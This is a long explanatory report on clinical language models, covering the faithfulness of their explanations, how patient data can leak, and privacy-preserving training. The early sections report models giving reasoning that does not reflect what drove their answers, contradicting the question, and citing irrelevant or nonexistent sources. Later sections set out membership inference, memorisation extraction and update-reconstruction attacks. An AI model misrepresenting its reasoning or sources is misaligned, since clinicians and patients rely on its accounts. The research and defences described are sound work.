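For GLM-4.7, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, harmless rewording changed the answer at least as often as deleting evidence the model had listed as important. This counts against those models' explanations, but it also means a high score may not reflect faithful reasons, so the difference in scores between right and wrong answers is weak evidence that right answers come with less faithful explanations.

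### What these tests can miss

Redundant evidence could account for many of the low scores. DiGeorge syndrome can cause both heart defects and a cleft palate. A doctor might honestly give both as reasons for the diagnosis but still make it from the heart defect alone, and this test would then count the cleft palate as an idle reason. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) raises the same objection to the experiment by Afolabi and colleagues. Deleting one step at a time can't distinguish an unnecessary step from one that overlaps with evidence still in the question. Deleting several clues together would help, and both experimental teams recommend it.

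Exam questions also differ from patient records. An exam writer chooses most details to point towards one answer or rule out another. A real record may mention diabetes in dozens of notes and contain results that a later test overturned, and it doesn't come with a list of options. Jiang and colleagues report that exam results only weakly predict how well a model does on real cases. They found no faithfulness test that used long free-text records, so nobody knows whether the 10% figure would be higher or lower on a ward.

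In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) altered clinical details instead of deleting them and checked whether the models' written reasoning reflected the change. When asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, the small model Llama-3.1-8B chose acetazolamide. When the team changed "acute" to "chronic", the model chose the same drug and its reasoning still discussed the acute form. The models whose reasoning the team could read failed to account for 72.9% of such edits in either their reasoning or their answers.

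That percentage probably overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the models were usually right not to change it. A good explanation can also leave out a detail that makes no difference, such as a patient's age when any adult would get the same drug. The mountain sickness example is more serious, because the reasoning contradicted the question.

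Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false, because a short text can't list everything that influenced a neural network. They planted hints in general-knowledge questions for three small models. By the usual standard, which requires the explanation to mention the hint, at least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful. But when they replaced the reasoning in those explanations with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases in one setting, so the reasoning had contributed to the answer without mentioning the hint. When the hint was a professor's suggestion and each question was tried 16 times, one model mentioned the hint at least once in nearly 90% of cases. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's formatting or metadata.

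This is a good argument against calling every such explanation a fabrication, but it gives a doctor little reassurance. A doctor reads one explanation, not 16, and if that explanation doesn't mention the wrong diagnosis in the referral letter, it can mislead the doctor whether it is incomplete or false.

Researchers can't yet settle this question by looking inside the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to fully understand its models' mechanisms to working on tools that can help with safety sooner. One reason is that newer models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

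### What a clinician can check instead

A doctor can check whether advice has good support without knowing how the model produced it. They can look up the cited guideline, read the quoted line of the record and confirm the facts the model used. A clinician would need much the same material for the independent review that American law expects exempt software to allow.

A cited source has to exist and concern the right subject. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), researchers asked language models about rare neuromuscular diseases and looked up every reference the models gave to PubMed, the main index of medical literature. Of 577 references from Claude Opus 4.6, 15% were relevant, 79% led to real articles on other subjects, and 6% did not exist. Rare diseases are a hard test, and the researchers were comparing the models with a system of their own, but the results still show that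 a link to a real article is not enough to establish that the source is relevant.

Citations are much better when the software gives the model the right documents. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 artificial questions that could be answered from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. The models received relevant sections and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. A program checked the wording, and another language model judged whether the quotation supported the whole claim. Two human readers mostly agreed with its judgements.

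| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims the quotation fully supported | Claims the supplied sections supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% | 39% |

Most of the shortfall came from quotations that supported only part of a claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin for a pregnant woman from 12 weeks to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. Its quotation covered the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not when to start. Only two of about 7,000 claims with exact quotations conflicted with the quoted text. As the last column shows, the missing support was often elsewhere in the sections the model had received, so poor quotation was a bigger problem than invented claims. However, some claims made a recommendation stronger than the guideline did or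 extended it to other patients. A doctor should look for these changes first, since they can alter treatment.

The conditions were favourable because the guidelines contained the answers. Zhang and colleagues also note that even a fully supported claim can be wrong if the guideline is out of date.

Clinicians need to take similar care with a model's quotations from the patient's record. Jiang and colleagues describe a study by Du and colleagues of 1,200 clinical documents, in which models preserved the original degree of diagnostic uncertainty less than half the time. A model can change "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia", so a clinician should read the original line rather than the model's paraphrase.

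Checking citations won't reveal what the model left out. For example, a model can quote an aspirin guideline accurately but overlook the patient's bleeding ulcer. Jiang and colleagues also cite a test by Ismail and colleagues with five deliberately difficult scenarios. The models met 80% to 90% of the low-stakes items on clinicians' checklists, but only 32% to 42% of the most safety-critical ones. The CORA experiment on skin disease suggested that citations can also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

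A system could also list the facts it used and let the clinician correct them. This is useful only if the advice changes to match the corrections. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on non-medical tasks, such as marking chemistry answers with a checklist. The models' final answers often matched their own checklists, but frequently failed to match after the researchers edited an entry. Most of this problem disappeared when the models passed the checklist to a simple program that worked out the final answer.

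A hospital could divide the work the same way. A language model would collect the patient's pulse, temperature and breathing rate from the notes, a nurse would correct any mistakes, and a program would add up a published point score. The nurse could then follow the whole calculation, although the language model might still have missed something important in the notes.

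## How can a clinical model expose patients' data?

Developers need patient records in bulk to train a clinical model, and the finished model uses one patient's data each time it gives advice. Both uses create new copies of the records, and training can also leave traces of them in the model. The table shows how the data moves through the life of a system.

| Stage | How data can get out | What an outsider needs |
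|---|---|---|
| Collection of records in a database | Theft or accidental release | Access to the database |
| Sharing of records without names | Re-identification | The records, plus another source that names people |
| Sharing of model updates between hospitals | Reconstruction | One hospital's update and the model it belongs to |
| Trained model | Membership inference | Access to the model, plus the person's record or much of it |
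| Trained model that generates text or records | Memorisation | Access to the model, and usually part of the record |
| Live queries to an outside model | Disclosure to the company running it | Nothing more, because the company receives the query |
| Stored logs of those queries | Theft, or reading by the company's staff | Access to the logs |

### Ordinary theft

In most known leaks of patient data, someone breaks into the computers of a hospital or its supplier and copies the files, which has nothing to do with how models learn. This happened in 2025 to Oracle Health, which supplies health record systems to hospitals. The breach affected nearly 20 million people, according to a filing with the Texas attorney general (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Texas AG Says Oracle Health’s 2025 Breach Affected 20M Individuals*). Earlier filings had given far lower counts (Kovacs, 2026, *Oracle Health Data Breach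 Tally Climbs to Nearly 20 Million*).

Other recent thefts are smaller but still very large. TechRadar's *More than 9.5 million patients affected by Aesto Health breach* describes an attack on a company that holds data for more than two dozen clients. New York's public hospital system has confirmed a breach affecting at least 1.8 million people, which it attributes to an unnamed vendor. SC Media's *Data extortion group claims 12 million patient records stolen* (2026) reports a criminal group's much higher, unconfirmed figure. Medical Daily's *America's Healthcare Data Breach Problem Has Reached Its Worst Level in History* (2026) puts the total for 2024 at 289 million Americans, which is most of the population and probably counts many people more than once.

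The attacks on trained models described below are laboratory demonstrations, which researchers carried out on models they had trained or obtained, using records they already held. In the most successful one, a model repeated identifiers from a set of 10,000 patient records. The Oracle Health breach affected about 2,000 times as many people as there were records in that set. A real attack on a model could go unnoticed, since the attacker would only have to send it questions. Even so, for most hospitals the main privacy risk of an AI project is probably the extra copies of records it leaves with suppliers.

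### Why removing names is not enough

In the 1990s, many US states gave or sold hospital data to researchers and companies after removing names and addresses. The data often still included each patient's ZIP code, date of birth and sex. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, describes buying the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. The list included the same three facts along with each voter's name and address, so anyone could match it to the hospital data.

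Matching works when few people share the same combination of postcode, birth date and sex. Cambridge's 5 postcodes, 2 sexes and 36,500 possible birth dates over a century make 365,000 combinations for 54,805 voters. Using the 1990 census, Sweeney estimated that these three details were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Golle repeated the estimate with the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63%. Less precise data makes people much harder to single out. With county in place of postcode, Sweeney's estimate fell to 18%.

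Facts that identify people only in combination are called quasi-identifiers, and medical records contain many of them. *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* (2025) cites an estimate by Rocher and colleagues that 15 attributes would identify 99.98% of Americans.

Identifiers are harder to remove from clinical notes than from tables because they can appear anywhere in the text. Hospitals use software to find and remove them, but it can fail badly on unfamiliar notes. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while simpler dictionary-based tools found 97%. Even software that removed every direct identifier would leave indirect clues to a patient's identity. *Privacy-Aware, Public-Aligned* (2025) sorts these clues into six groups, including rare diseases or events, places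 and organisations, and involvement with the police.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, measured how much such clues reveal. They used a standard tool to remove the identifiers from 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at a New York hospital. They then trained a small language model to predict six facts from each cleaned note: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the neighbourhood was rich or poor, and the year and month of the note. It predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. For borough, the AUROC was 0.78 with cleaned notes and 0.83 with the originals, so removing the identifiers hid little about where patients lived.

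The team then searched a patient database for everyone who matched the guesses and picked one match at random. At best, this found the right patient 0.34% of the time, about 37 times the best rate from always guessing the most common values. Without other information, an attacker couldn't tell which few names were right. The attacker would also need a database of all the hospital's patients, which few outsiders have.

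On the other hand, someone who also searched social media might do better, and patients with rare histories are easier to find than average. But in a larger database, more people match each set of guesses, so the chance of picking the right one falls. The researchers therefore go too far when they apply the 0.34% to all 278 million urban Americans and conclude that more than 800,000 are at risk.

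### Working out who was in the training data

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a person's record was in its training data. Training adjusts a model to do well on the records it is trained on, so the model tends to be more confident about those records than about new ones. An attacker who already has somebody's record can submit it and check whether the model is unusually confident.

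The attack reveals that a person's record was in the training data. It reveals little about the record's contents, since the attacker must already have the record, but membership can itself be sensitive. For example, if a developer trained a model only on patients of an HIV clinic, membership would reveal the diagnosis. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) explains that small hospital datasets increase the risk, because a model trained on few patients is more likely to learn their individual peculiarities.

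Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, tested whether an attacker could identify the training data of Llemr, a language model that answers questions about health records. They used 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 others. The attack had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. When set to wrongly flag 1% of the other pairs (100), it correctly flagged 1.46% of the training pairs (146). Rewording the questions and answers made almost no difference, so the attacker wouldn't need the exact text.

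A real attacker would do worse than 146 to 100, because only a small share of the people they were curious about would be in the training data. A test for a rare disease has a low positive predictive value for the same reason. But the experiment covers one model and fairly simple attacks. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing that a standard attack substantially underestimates leakage, so an attack's weak result doesn't show that a model is safe.

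### Models that repeat their training data

A generative model can also reproduce parts of its training data. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, trained a small open language model to diagnose disease from 10,000 inpatient records at Yale, leaving the identifiers in to measure leakage. They prompted the model with text from the same records and compared its output with the originals. In 10,000 responses, the model reproduced 3,192 identifiers: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

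Some of these would not identify a patient. The researchers' example of a name is a doctor's signature on a report, and HIPAA, the American health privacy law, does not count an age under 90 as an identifier. But the model also repeated private information that no list of identifiers covers. In 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the records, the researchers found 98 such details, including 19 mentions of a history of drug, alcohol or tobacco use.

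The model leaks most to an attacker who already has a long passage from the patient's record. With a prompt of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), it reproduced an exact run of 30 tokens in 2.3% of tests. With 500 tokens, it did so in 28%. The same model without the Yale training did so in 7% of tests with the long prompt, presumably because hospital notes share a lot of standard wording. The experiment doesn't show how much a stranger could extract.

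Stopping training early would not have solved the problem. In a related model, repetition rose substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, but diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested a model that works with coded entries for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests instead of text. They had trained it on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. They prompted it with facts about a patient, leaving out any code directly related to a sensitive condition, and generated many possible continuations of the record. They counted the patient as flagged if the condition appeared in more than 30% of the continuations.

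| What the attacker knows | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | None flagged | None flagged | None flagged |
| First 10 codes in the record | 6 flagged, 35% correctly | 49 flagged, 47% correctly | 8 flagged, 89% correctly |
| First 50 codes in the record | 23 flagged, 41% correctly | 162 flagged, 58% correctly | 202 flagged, 72% correctly |

Only about 6% of patients had one of the mental health diagnoses, so an attacker who knew 50 codes and was right 72% of the time would have learned something. But the model flagged only 11% of the patients with those diagnoses, and a correct flag doesn't prove that it memorized the patient's data. For one patient, it predicted HIV after a very low count of a type of white blood cell, as a doctor might. Its prediction of alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old was more suspicious, because the prompt revealed little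 about the patient except a history of falls.

To test whether the model had memorised a particular patient or was inferring from a general pattern, the researchers changed the patient's age and ran the model again. If the model had memorised that patient, the prediction should have disappeared. In the two examples they show, it stayed much the same for similar ages, which suggests a general pattern. A more direct check would be to compare the model's predictions for patients in the training data with those for similar patients left out of it.

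The team also prompted the model with diagnoses that appeared only once in the training data, because patients with rare conditions are easier to identify. Two of these prompts led to worrying predictions, but the diagnoses in the prompts were sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, so anyone who could write them already knew that the patient had a drug or mental health problem. Membership inference had no statistically significant success, even with up to 1,024 tokens of a patient's record.

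These tests showed little harm to privacy beyond what the attacker could infer from facts they already had. Such inference can still hurt patients, but removing their records from the training data would not protect them, because it can hurt patients who were never in the data just as much. The Yale results are more worrying, probably because that model was trained on free text that still contained names and dates.

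### Updates shared between hospitals

In federated learning, hospitals train one model together by exchanging model updates instead of patient records. An update is a list of changes to the model's internal numbers, calculated from a hospital's records, so it contains information about them. With logistic regression, the update from a single patient is the list of that patient's measurements, all multiplied by the same number, so anyone who sees it can practically read the record.

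Updates to a neural network are hard to read directly, but an attacker can search for invented data that would have produced the same update. Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) that this search can recover images and text almost exactly when an update comes from very few examples. An update averaged over hundreds of patients is much harder to reverse.

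To reconstruct patients' data, an attacker needs one hospital's separate update and a copy of the model from when the update was made, but doesn't need to know anything about the patients. The most likely attacker is therefore whoever runs the central server. A reconstructed scan or set of blood results would have no name attached unless the name was in the data.

### Questions sent to an outside model

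The strongest language models usually run on their developers' computers, so a hospital that wants advice from one has to send it patient data. In *PrivMeSA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a compromise in which a smaller model inside the hospital handles the case and queries an outside model for help. They used records of real emergency visits and added invented names, jobs, employers, addresses and relatives.

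The inside model had instructions not to send registration details and to give age ranges instead of exact ages, but it still sent at least one of the invented details in 94% of cases. The researchers had set up some of the outside models to ask about work, home and household, so an ordinary service might collect less. Even so, the result shows that a written instruction to protect privacy is a weak safeguard.

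In 48% of visits, the medical facts also narrowed the patient down to ten or fewer of the 205,504 people in the emergency department's records. When the team combined the messages from all of a patient's visits, this rose to 92%, and typically only one person matched. As in the New York study, the attacker would need the hospital's own records to make the match. The researchers also assumed that the outside models keep every message and pool them.

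A company's terms determine whether it keeps messages. Stored messages are another copy of the patient's record, which hackers can steal and the company's staff may be able to read. Wang and colleagues used Microsoft's cloud service for their experiment and opted out of human review.

### American law

HIPAA applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. It lets a hospital send identifiable notes to an outside language model for a patient's treatment if the vendor has signed a business associate agreement. This contract limits what the vendor may do with the notes and requires the vendor to protect them, report breaches and, where feasible, return or destroy the data when the contract ends. A doctor who pastes such a note into a personal chatbot account would usually break the law, because there is normally no such agreement with the vendor.

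A hospital's contract with the vendor should state how long the vendor keeps queries and whether it may train models on them. Many hospitals have stricter rules than HIPAA's. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* reports that data use agreements and institutional policy often forbid sending notes to hosted models.

Hospitals can instead de-identify the notes first. Stanford HAI's *De-Identifying Medical Patient Data Doesn’t Protect Our Privacy* describes the two routes HIPAA allows. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 types of identifier, such as names and addresses. Under expert determination, a specialist certifies that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Safe Harbor prohibits full birth dates and five-digit postcodes, which blocks Sweeney's original method, but it doesn't require hospitals to remove most indirect clues in a note. The software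 vendor IntuitionLabs cites a later field study in which Sweeney correctly named 25% of the participants in a dataset that met the Safe Harbor standard.

Once data are de-identified, HIPAA no longer protects them, and the recipient can sell them. SAN's *HIPAA promised to keep your medical data secret* values this trade at more than $9 billion. De-identification also removes information that a model may need to give live advice. Safe Harbor, for example, removes exact dates, which can show whether a fever began before or after an operation.

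### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts health data in a special category that organisations may not process unless an exception applies. One exception covers medical care by professionals bound to secrecy, and others cover explicit consent and some research. A European hospital that sends notes to an outside model needs such an exception, a contract that restricts the vendor to the hospital's instructions, and a lawful basis for any transfer outside Europe. It must usually assess the risks to patients beforehand as well.

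The hospital usually still has these duties after it removes names, because it can still link each note to a patient. The vendor may not have the same duties. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that such data may not count as personal for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone.

A trained model can itself contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board brings together national privacy regulators. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, and that its answers could reveal such data, even by accident. Regulators should decide case by case, considering every method that someone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. They may expect a public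 model to resist attacks better than one that only a hospital's employees can reach.

The Yale model would probably fail this test if its developers published it. The result would be less clear for the model trained on coded Boston records, because experiments found little evidence of memorisation and the records were already de-identified.

The opinion also affects hospitals that only use a model. If the model still contains personal data, the hospital should check that the developer trained it lawfully, and check more thoroughly when its own use of the model carries more risk. Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* reports that the board left special-category data outside the opinion's scope. The opinion therefore gives hospitals general principles but no specific answer on health records.

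The European Health Data Space regulation, in force since March 2025, will change how developers obtain records for training. Most of its rules on reusing health data apply from March 2029. A developer will apply to a national body for a permit, work on the records inside a secure computing environment, and take out only results that contain no personal data. To take out a trained model, the developer will have to show that the model itself contains none, which is also the issue in the EDPB's opinion. The regulation forbids users to try to identify patients, and it lets patients opt out of the reuse of their data.

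A hospital that queries an outside model about a current patient will not need one of these permits, because it is using the data for care. The GDPR will still govern those queries. But the hospital will have to make its records available to developers who have permits.

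## What do privacy-preserving methods protect, and what do they cost?

Privacy-preserving methods let hospitals and developers train or use a clinical model while exposing less patient data, but each method prevents only some kinds of leak. Federated learning, for example, keeps records inside the hospital but does not stop a finished model from repeating its training data. Most of the methods also make the model less accurate, and the loss is sometimes much larger for some patients than for others.

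### Training a model without pooling the records

Google researchers introduced federated learning in 2016 for neural networks, and *Privacy-preserving decentralized learning methods for biomedical applications* notes that it now also works with logistic regression and decision trees. A central server coordinates the training:

1. The server sends every hospital the same starting model.
2. Each hospital trains that model on its own records for a short time.
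3. Each hospital sends its updated model back to the server.
4. The server averages the updated models, giving more weight to hospitals with more patients.
5. The server sends out the average, and the cycle repeats until the model stops improving.

If hospital k has nₖ patients and arrives at the value wₖ for some number in the model, and the hospitals have N patients in total, the average is:

w = Σ (nₖ / N) × wₖ

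Suppose three hospitals use logistic regression to predict death, and each fits a coefficient for high lactate. The hospital with 10,000 patients gets 0.5, the one with 3,000 gets 0.8, and the one with 1,000 gets 1.2. The shared coefficient is the average weighted by number of patients, (5,000 + 2,400 + 1,200) ÷ 14,000, or about 0.61. For a neural network, the server does the same calculation for each of the network's millions of weights.

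The smallest hospital has only 7% of the patients, so its result barely affects the average. For example, a patient there might have a predicted risk of 10% without the high lactate. The hospital's own coefficient raises that to 27%, but the shared one raises it only to 17%. If the doctors treat everyone above 20%, they won't treat this patient when they use the shared model.

The shared model could still be better, because 1,000 patients is a small sample and the 1.2 may be partly due to chance. But if lactate really is a stronger warning sign among this hospital's patients, the average fits them poorly. The hospital can find out only by testing the shared model on its own patients.

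Manjah, Remacle and colleagues simulated this problem in *Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data* by dividing one hospital's records unevenly among invented hospitals. With plain averaging, the model's mean score was 0.806, but it scored only 0.757 at the worst-served hospital. When each hospital kept part of the model private and shared the rest, the worst score rose to 0.822. This personalised version had no advantage when the data were more even, and it did slightly worse than plain averaging on a set of artificial patients.

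Another remedy is to weight hospitals by how well the model performs for them instead of by how many patients they have. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* (Mir, Abbas and Lee, 2026) reports that such methods substantially reduced the differences between hospitals with little loss of overall accuracy.

Most hospitals probably gain from training models together without pooling their records. Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models*, reviewed 160 studies of models trained this way, most of them federated. These models had a higher AUROC than single-hospital models in 82% of comparisons. Comparisons with models trained on pooled records were split about evenly, with the pooled model ahead in 51%.

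The federated models did worse on accuracy, with the pooled model more accurate in 78% of comparisons. They apparently ranked patients about as well as the pooled model but were worse at deciding which ones to flag. The gap was usually small, typically 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points where both models scored at least 0.80. But in up to 18% of comparisons, only the pooled model reached 0.80, and the gap was widest for sensitivity, at a median of 16 points. Diniz and colleagues suggest that averaging dilutes the signal from rare cases, which would make missed diagnoses the main risk.

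### Hiding each hospital's update

Whoever runs the server may be able to reconstruct patients' records from the model update a hospital sends. *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) tested an attack in which a dishonest server operator could choose the model's design and the training settings. When the operator made hospitals train on one image at a time, the attack recovered nearly every image perfectly. With a normal batch of 3,328 images, it recovered fewer than 5%.

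Secure aggregation lets the server compute the total of the updates without seeing any individual update. In a simple version, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number. One hospital adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. In the lactate example, hospitals A and B might agree on 7,000, A and C on 2,000, and B and C on 4,000.

| Hospital | Patients × coefficient | Secret numbers | What the server receives |
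|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | +7,000 − 2,000 | 10,000 |
| B | 2,400 | −7,000 + 4,000 | −600 |
| C | 1,200 | +2,000 − 4,000 | −800 |
| Total | 8,600 | 0 | 8,600 |

The server still gets 8,600 and divides it by 14,000 to find 0.61, but it can't learn anything about any one hospital from the three numbers it received. Real systems use much larger random numbers and must handle hospitals that drop out partway through.

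Secure aggregation hides each hospital's figure from the server, but the total can still reveal something. If only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. Secure aggregation also doesn't affect what the finished model has memorised.

Homomorphic encryption, which lets the server compute on encrypted numbers, offers similar protection. Twelve of the 38 studies that Mir and colleagues reviewed used it, and several reported that training took substantially longer.

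### A limit on what one record can change

Differential privacy deals with the finished model. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 as a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change what a computation reveals. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one record. A computation M that involves some randomness is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results O:

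Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

If ε (epsilon) is 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so no result can be more than 2.7 times as likely with a patient's record as without it. The parameter δ (delta) allows for a small probability that this limit fails. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping δ no higher than one divided by the number of records.

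The randomness usually comes from added noise. Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have HIV. One patient can change the count by at most 1, so the hospital can add random noise with an average size of 1/ε. At an ε of 1, a true count of 130 might be published as 129 or 132. At an ε of 0.1, the published count would typically be off by about 10.

Training a model this way takes more steps:

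1. The software picks a random batch of patients and calculates, for each one separately, how the model should change to predict that patient better.
2. It clips each patient's change to a maximum length. If a patient would move one weight by 3 and another by 4, the change has a length of 5, and with a limit of 1 it shrinks to 0.6 and 0.8.
3. It adds up the clipped changes and adds enough random noise to hide any single patient's contribution.
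4. It updates the model with the noisy total, adds to a running tally of epsilon, and starts again with a new batch.

Every training step reveals a little more about the data, so the total epsilon matters. Two steps with an epsilon of 1 each have a combined epsilon of at most 2. Training can take thousands of steps, so developers use finer accounting methods that give a much lower total than simple addition. The published total can still be too low. Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) point out in *Chasing Your Long Tails* that their total leaves out the trial runs they used to choose the settings.

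The guarantee also applies to each record separately, so a patient with several records has weaker protection than the stated epsilon implies. This was true of some patients in a dataset that Ziller and colleagues used, because they had contributed more than one scan.

### What a given epsilon promises

An attacker may want to know whether a particular person's record is in the training data. If δ is zero, access to the model can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε. An attacker who starts at even odds can therefore reach a probability of at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

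| Epsilon | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

These are upper limits for an attacker who knows everything except whether this one record is in the dataset, and real attackers would be much less successful. But at an epsilon of 8 the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Mohammadi and colleagues describe values from 5 to 10 as strong privacy, and most of the medical studies they reviewed use values in that range. That label overstates the guarantee, although noise at that level can still defeat many practical attacks.

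### The cost in accuracy

In early results on hospital records, adding noise to protect privacy made predictions much worse. Suriyakumar and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the records of 21,877 stays. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.82 without added noise and 0.60 at an epsilon of 3.54. A neural network fell from 0.79 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The drop was smaller when predicting which patients would stay more than three days, from 0.69 to 0.60 with logistic regression.

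Clipping probably explains the difference. Long stays were common in this dataset and deaths were rare. Learning from a rare kind of patient tends to require a large change to the model, and clipping reduces large changes the most.

The same team's chest X-ray model also fell, from 0.84 to 0.49. But it had already dropped to 0.51 at an epsilon of 174,000, which provides almost no privacy. That suggests their training method worked poorly with any amount of clipping and noise.

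Later studies used smaller networks and often started from a model already trained on other images. The table shows two results by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, which Mohammadi and colleagues summarise, and three from Ziller and colleagues, who trained their models from scratch. The Matthews correlation is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The Dice score measures how well the model's outline of a tumour overlaps with the true one.

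| Task | Measure | No noise | Epsilon 0.5 to 1 | Epsilon about 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | AUROC | 0.897 | 0.840 | 0.874 |
| Abdominal CT scans | AUROC | 0.997 | 0.920 | 0.993 |
| 1.3 million scans, 165 categories | Matthews correlation | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 10,015 photographs of skin lesions | Matthews correlation | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Liver tumours in 131 CT scans | Dice score | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

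The last three rows show how much dataset size matters. The model trained on 1.3 million scans kept 90% of its score even at an epsilon of 1, because the noise averages out over many patients. With only 131 scans, the model could hardly find a tumour at any of the usual levels of epsilon. Ziller and colleagues also note that most FDA-approved medical algorithms were trained on fewer than 1,000 samples.

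Starting from a trained model helps when the dataset is small. In one of the studies by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, noisy training from scratch did not produce a useful model, while noisy training from an existing model worked well. But if the existing model was trained on other patients' scans without privacy protection, it may leak those scans instead.

There are fewer good results for health records, which most risk scores use. In one tabular-data study listed by Mohammadi and colleagues, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.92 at an epsilon of 10 and to 0.70 at an epsilon of 1. A hospital that wants a sepsis score with a strong privacy guarantee should expect a bigger loss of performance than the X-ray results suggest.

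### The cost to small groups of patients

The average loss of accuracy can hide a larger loss for patients in minority groups. Clipping and noise do the most damage to patterns that only a few records support, and these groups have fewer records.

Suriyakumar and colleagues looked for this effect and found no wider gap between Black and white patients on the usual fairness measures. They think the models performed so poorly for everyone that there was little room for a gap. They then estimated how much each group's training records helped to predict outcomes for Black patients. The most helpful records came from other Black patients when the models were trained without privacy protection, but from white patients when they were trained with strong protection. This shift is only weak evidence of harm, because the estimates varied far more from patient to patient than between privacy levels.

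The evidence has not improved much since. Only five of the 74 studies in the 2025 review by Mohammadi and colleagues explicitly examined fairness. The effects depended on the task. In a study that detected neurological disorders from speech, accuracy fell much more for some age groups than for others. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, argues that there are fundamental limits to achieving privacy, accuracy and fairness together, and that research has mostly ignored fairness.

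Giving patients with unusual records less privacy would let the model learn more from them. Suriyakumar and colleagues reject this because it would expose the people who often have the most reason to distrust hospitals. Collecting more records from small groups would help with both problems, but it takes longer than changing the privacy setting.

### Is a very large epsilon better than nothing?

Ziller and colleagues argue that the usual privacy guarantee protects against an unrealistic attacker. Someone who already has a patient's scan learns little by finding out that it was in the training data. Patients would worry more about a stranger reconstructing the scan, which is much harder because it requires recovering millions of pieces of information instead of a single yes or no.

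They therefore added a tiny amount of noise and repeated the dishonest-server attack. At an epsilon of one billion, the skin lesion and liver models were statistically indistinguishable from models trained without noise. The attack recovered practically all the images without noise and none with it. The team concludes that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent.

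The main objection is that an epsilon of one billion guarantees no protection. The mathematical limit on reconstruction at that level is 100%, so the images are protected only as long as nobody invents a better attack. Ziller and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against treating their results as permission to use any epsilon. At an epsilon of 8, no attack could reconstruct more than 0.04% of the images in their largest dataset, though the limit for the liver scans was 18%.

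The comparison also makes the noise look more useful than it would usually be. Without noise, the server's success depended on making hospitals train on one image at a time, and a normal batch size already protected more than 95% of the images in the largest dataset. A hospital could also spot such a server by checking the model the server sends.

Membership itself is sometimes sensitive, as in the HIV clinic example. The argument based on scan size also doesn't apply to text, where a name or a diagnosis is only a few words long.

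A little noise is still worth adding if it doesn't reduce accuracy. But a developer who does this should publish the epsilon, because a model described as using differential privacy could have an epsilon of 1 or one billion.

### Synthetic records and models inside the hospital

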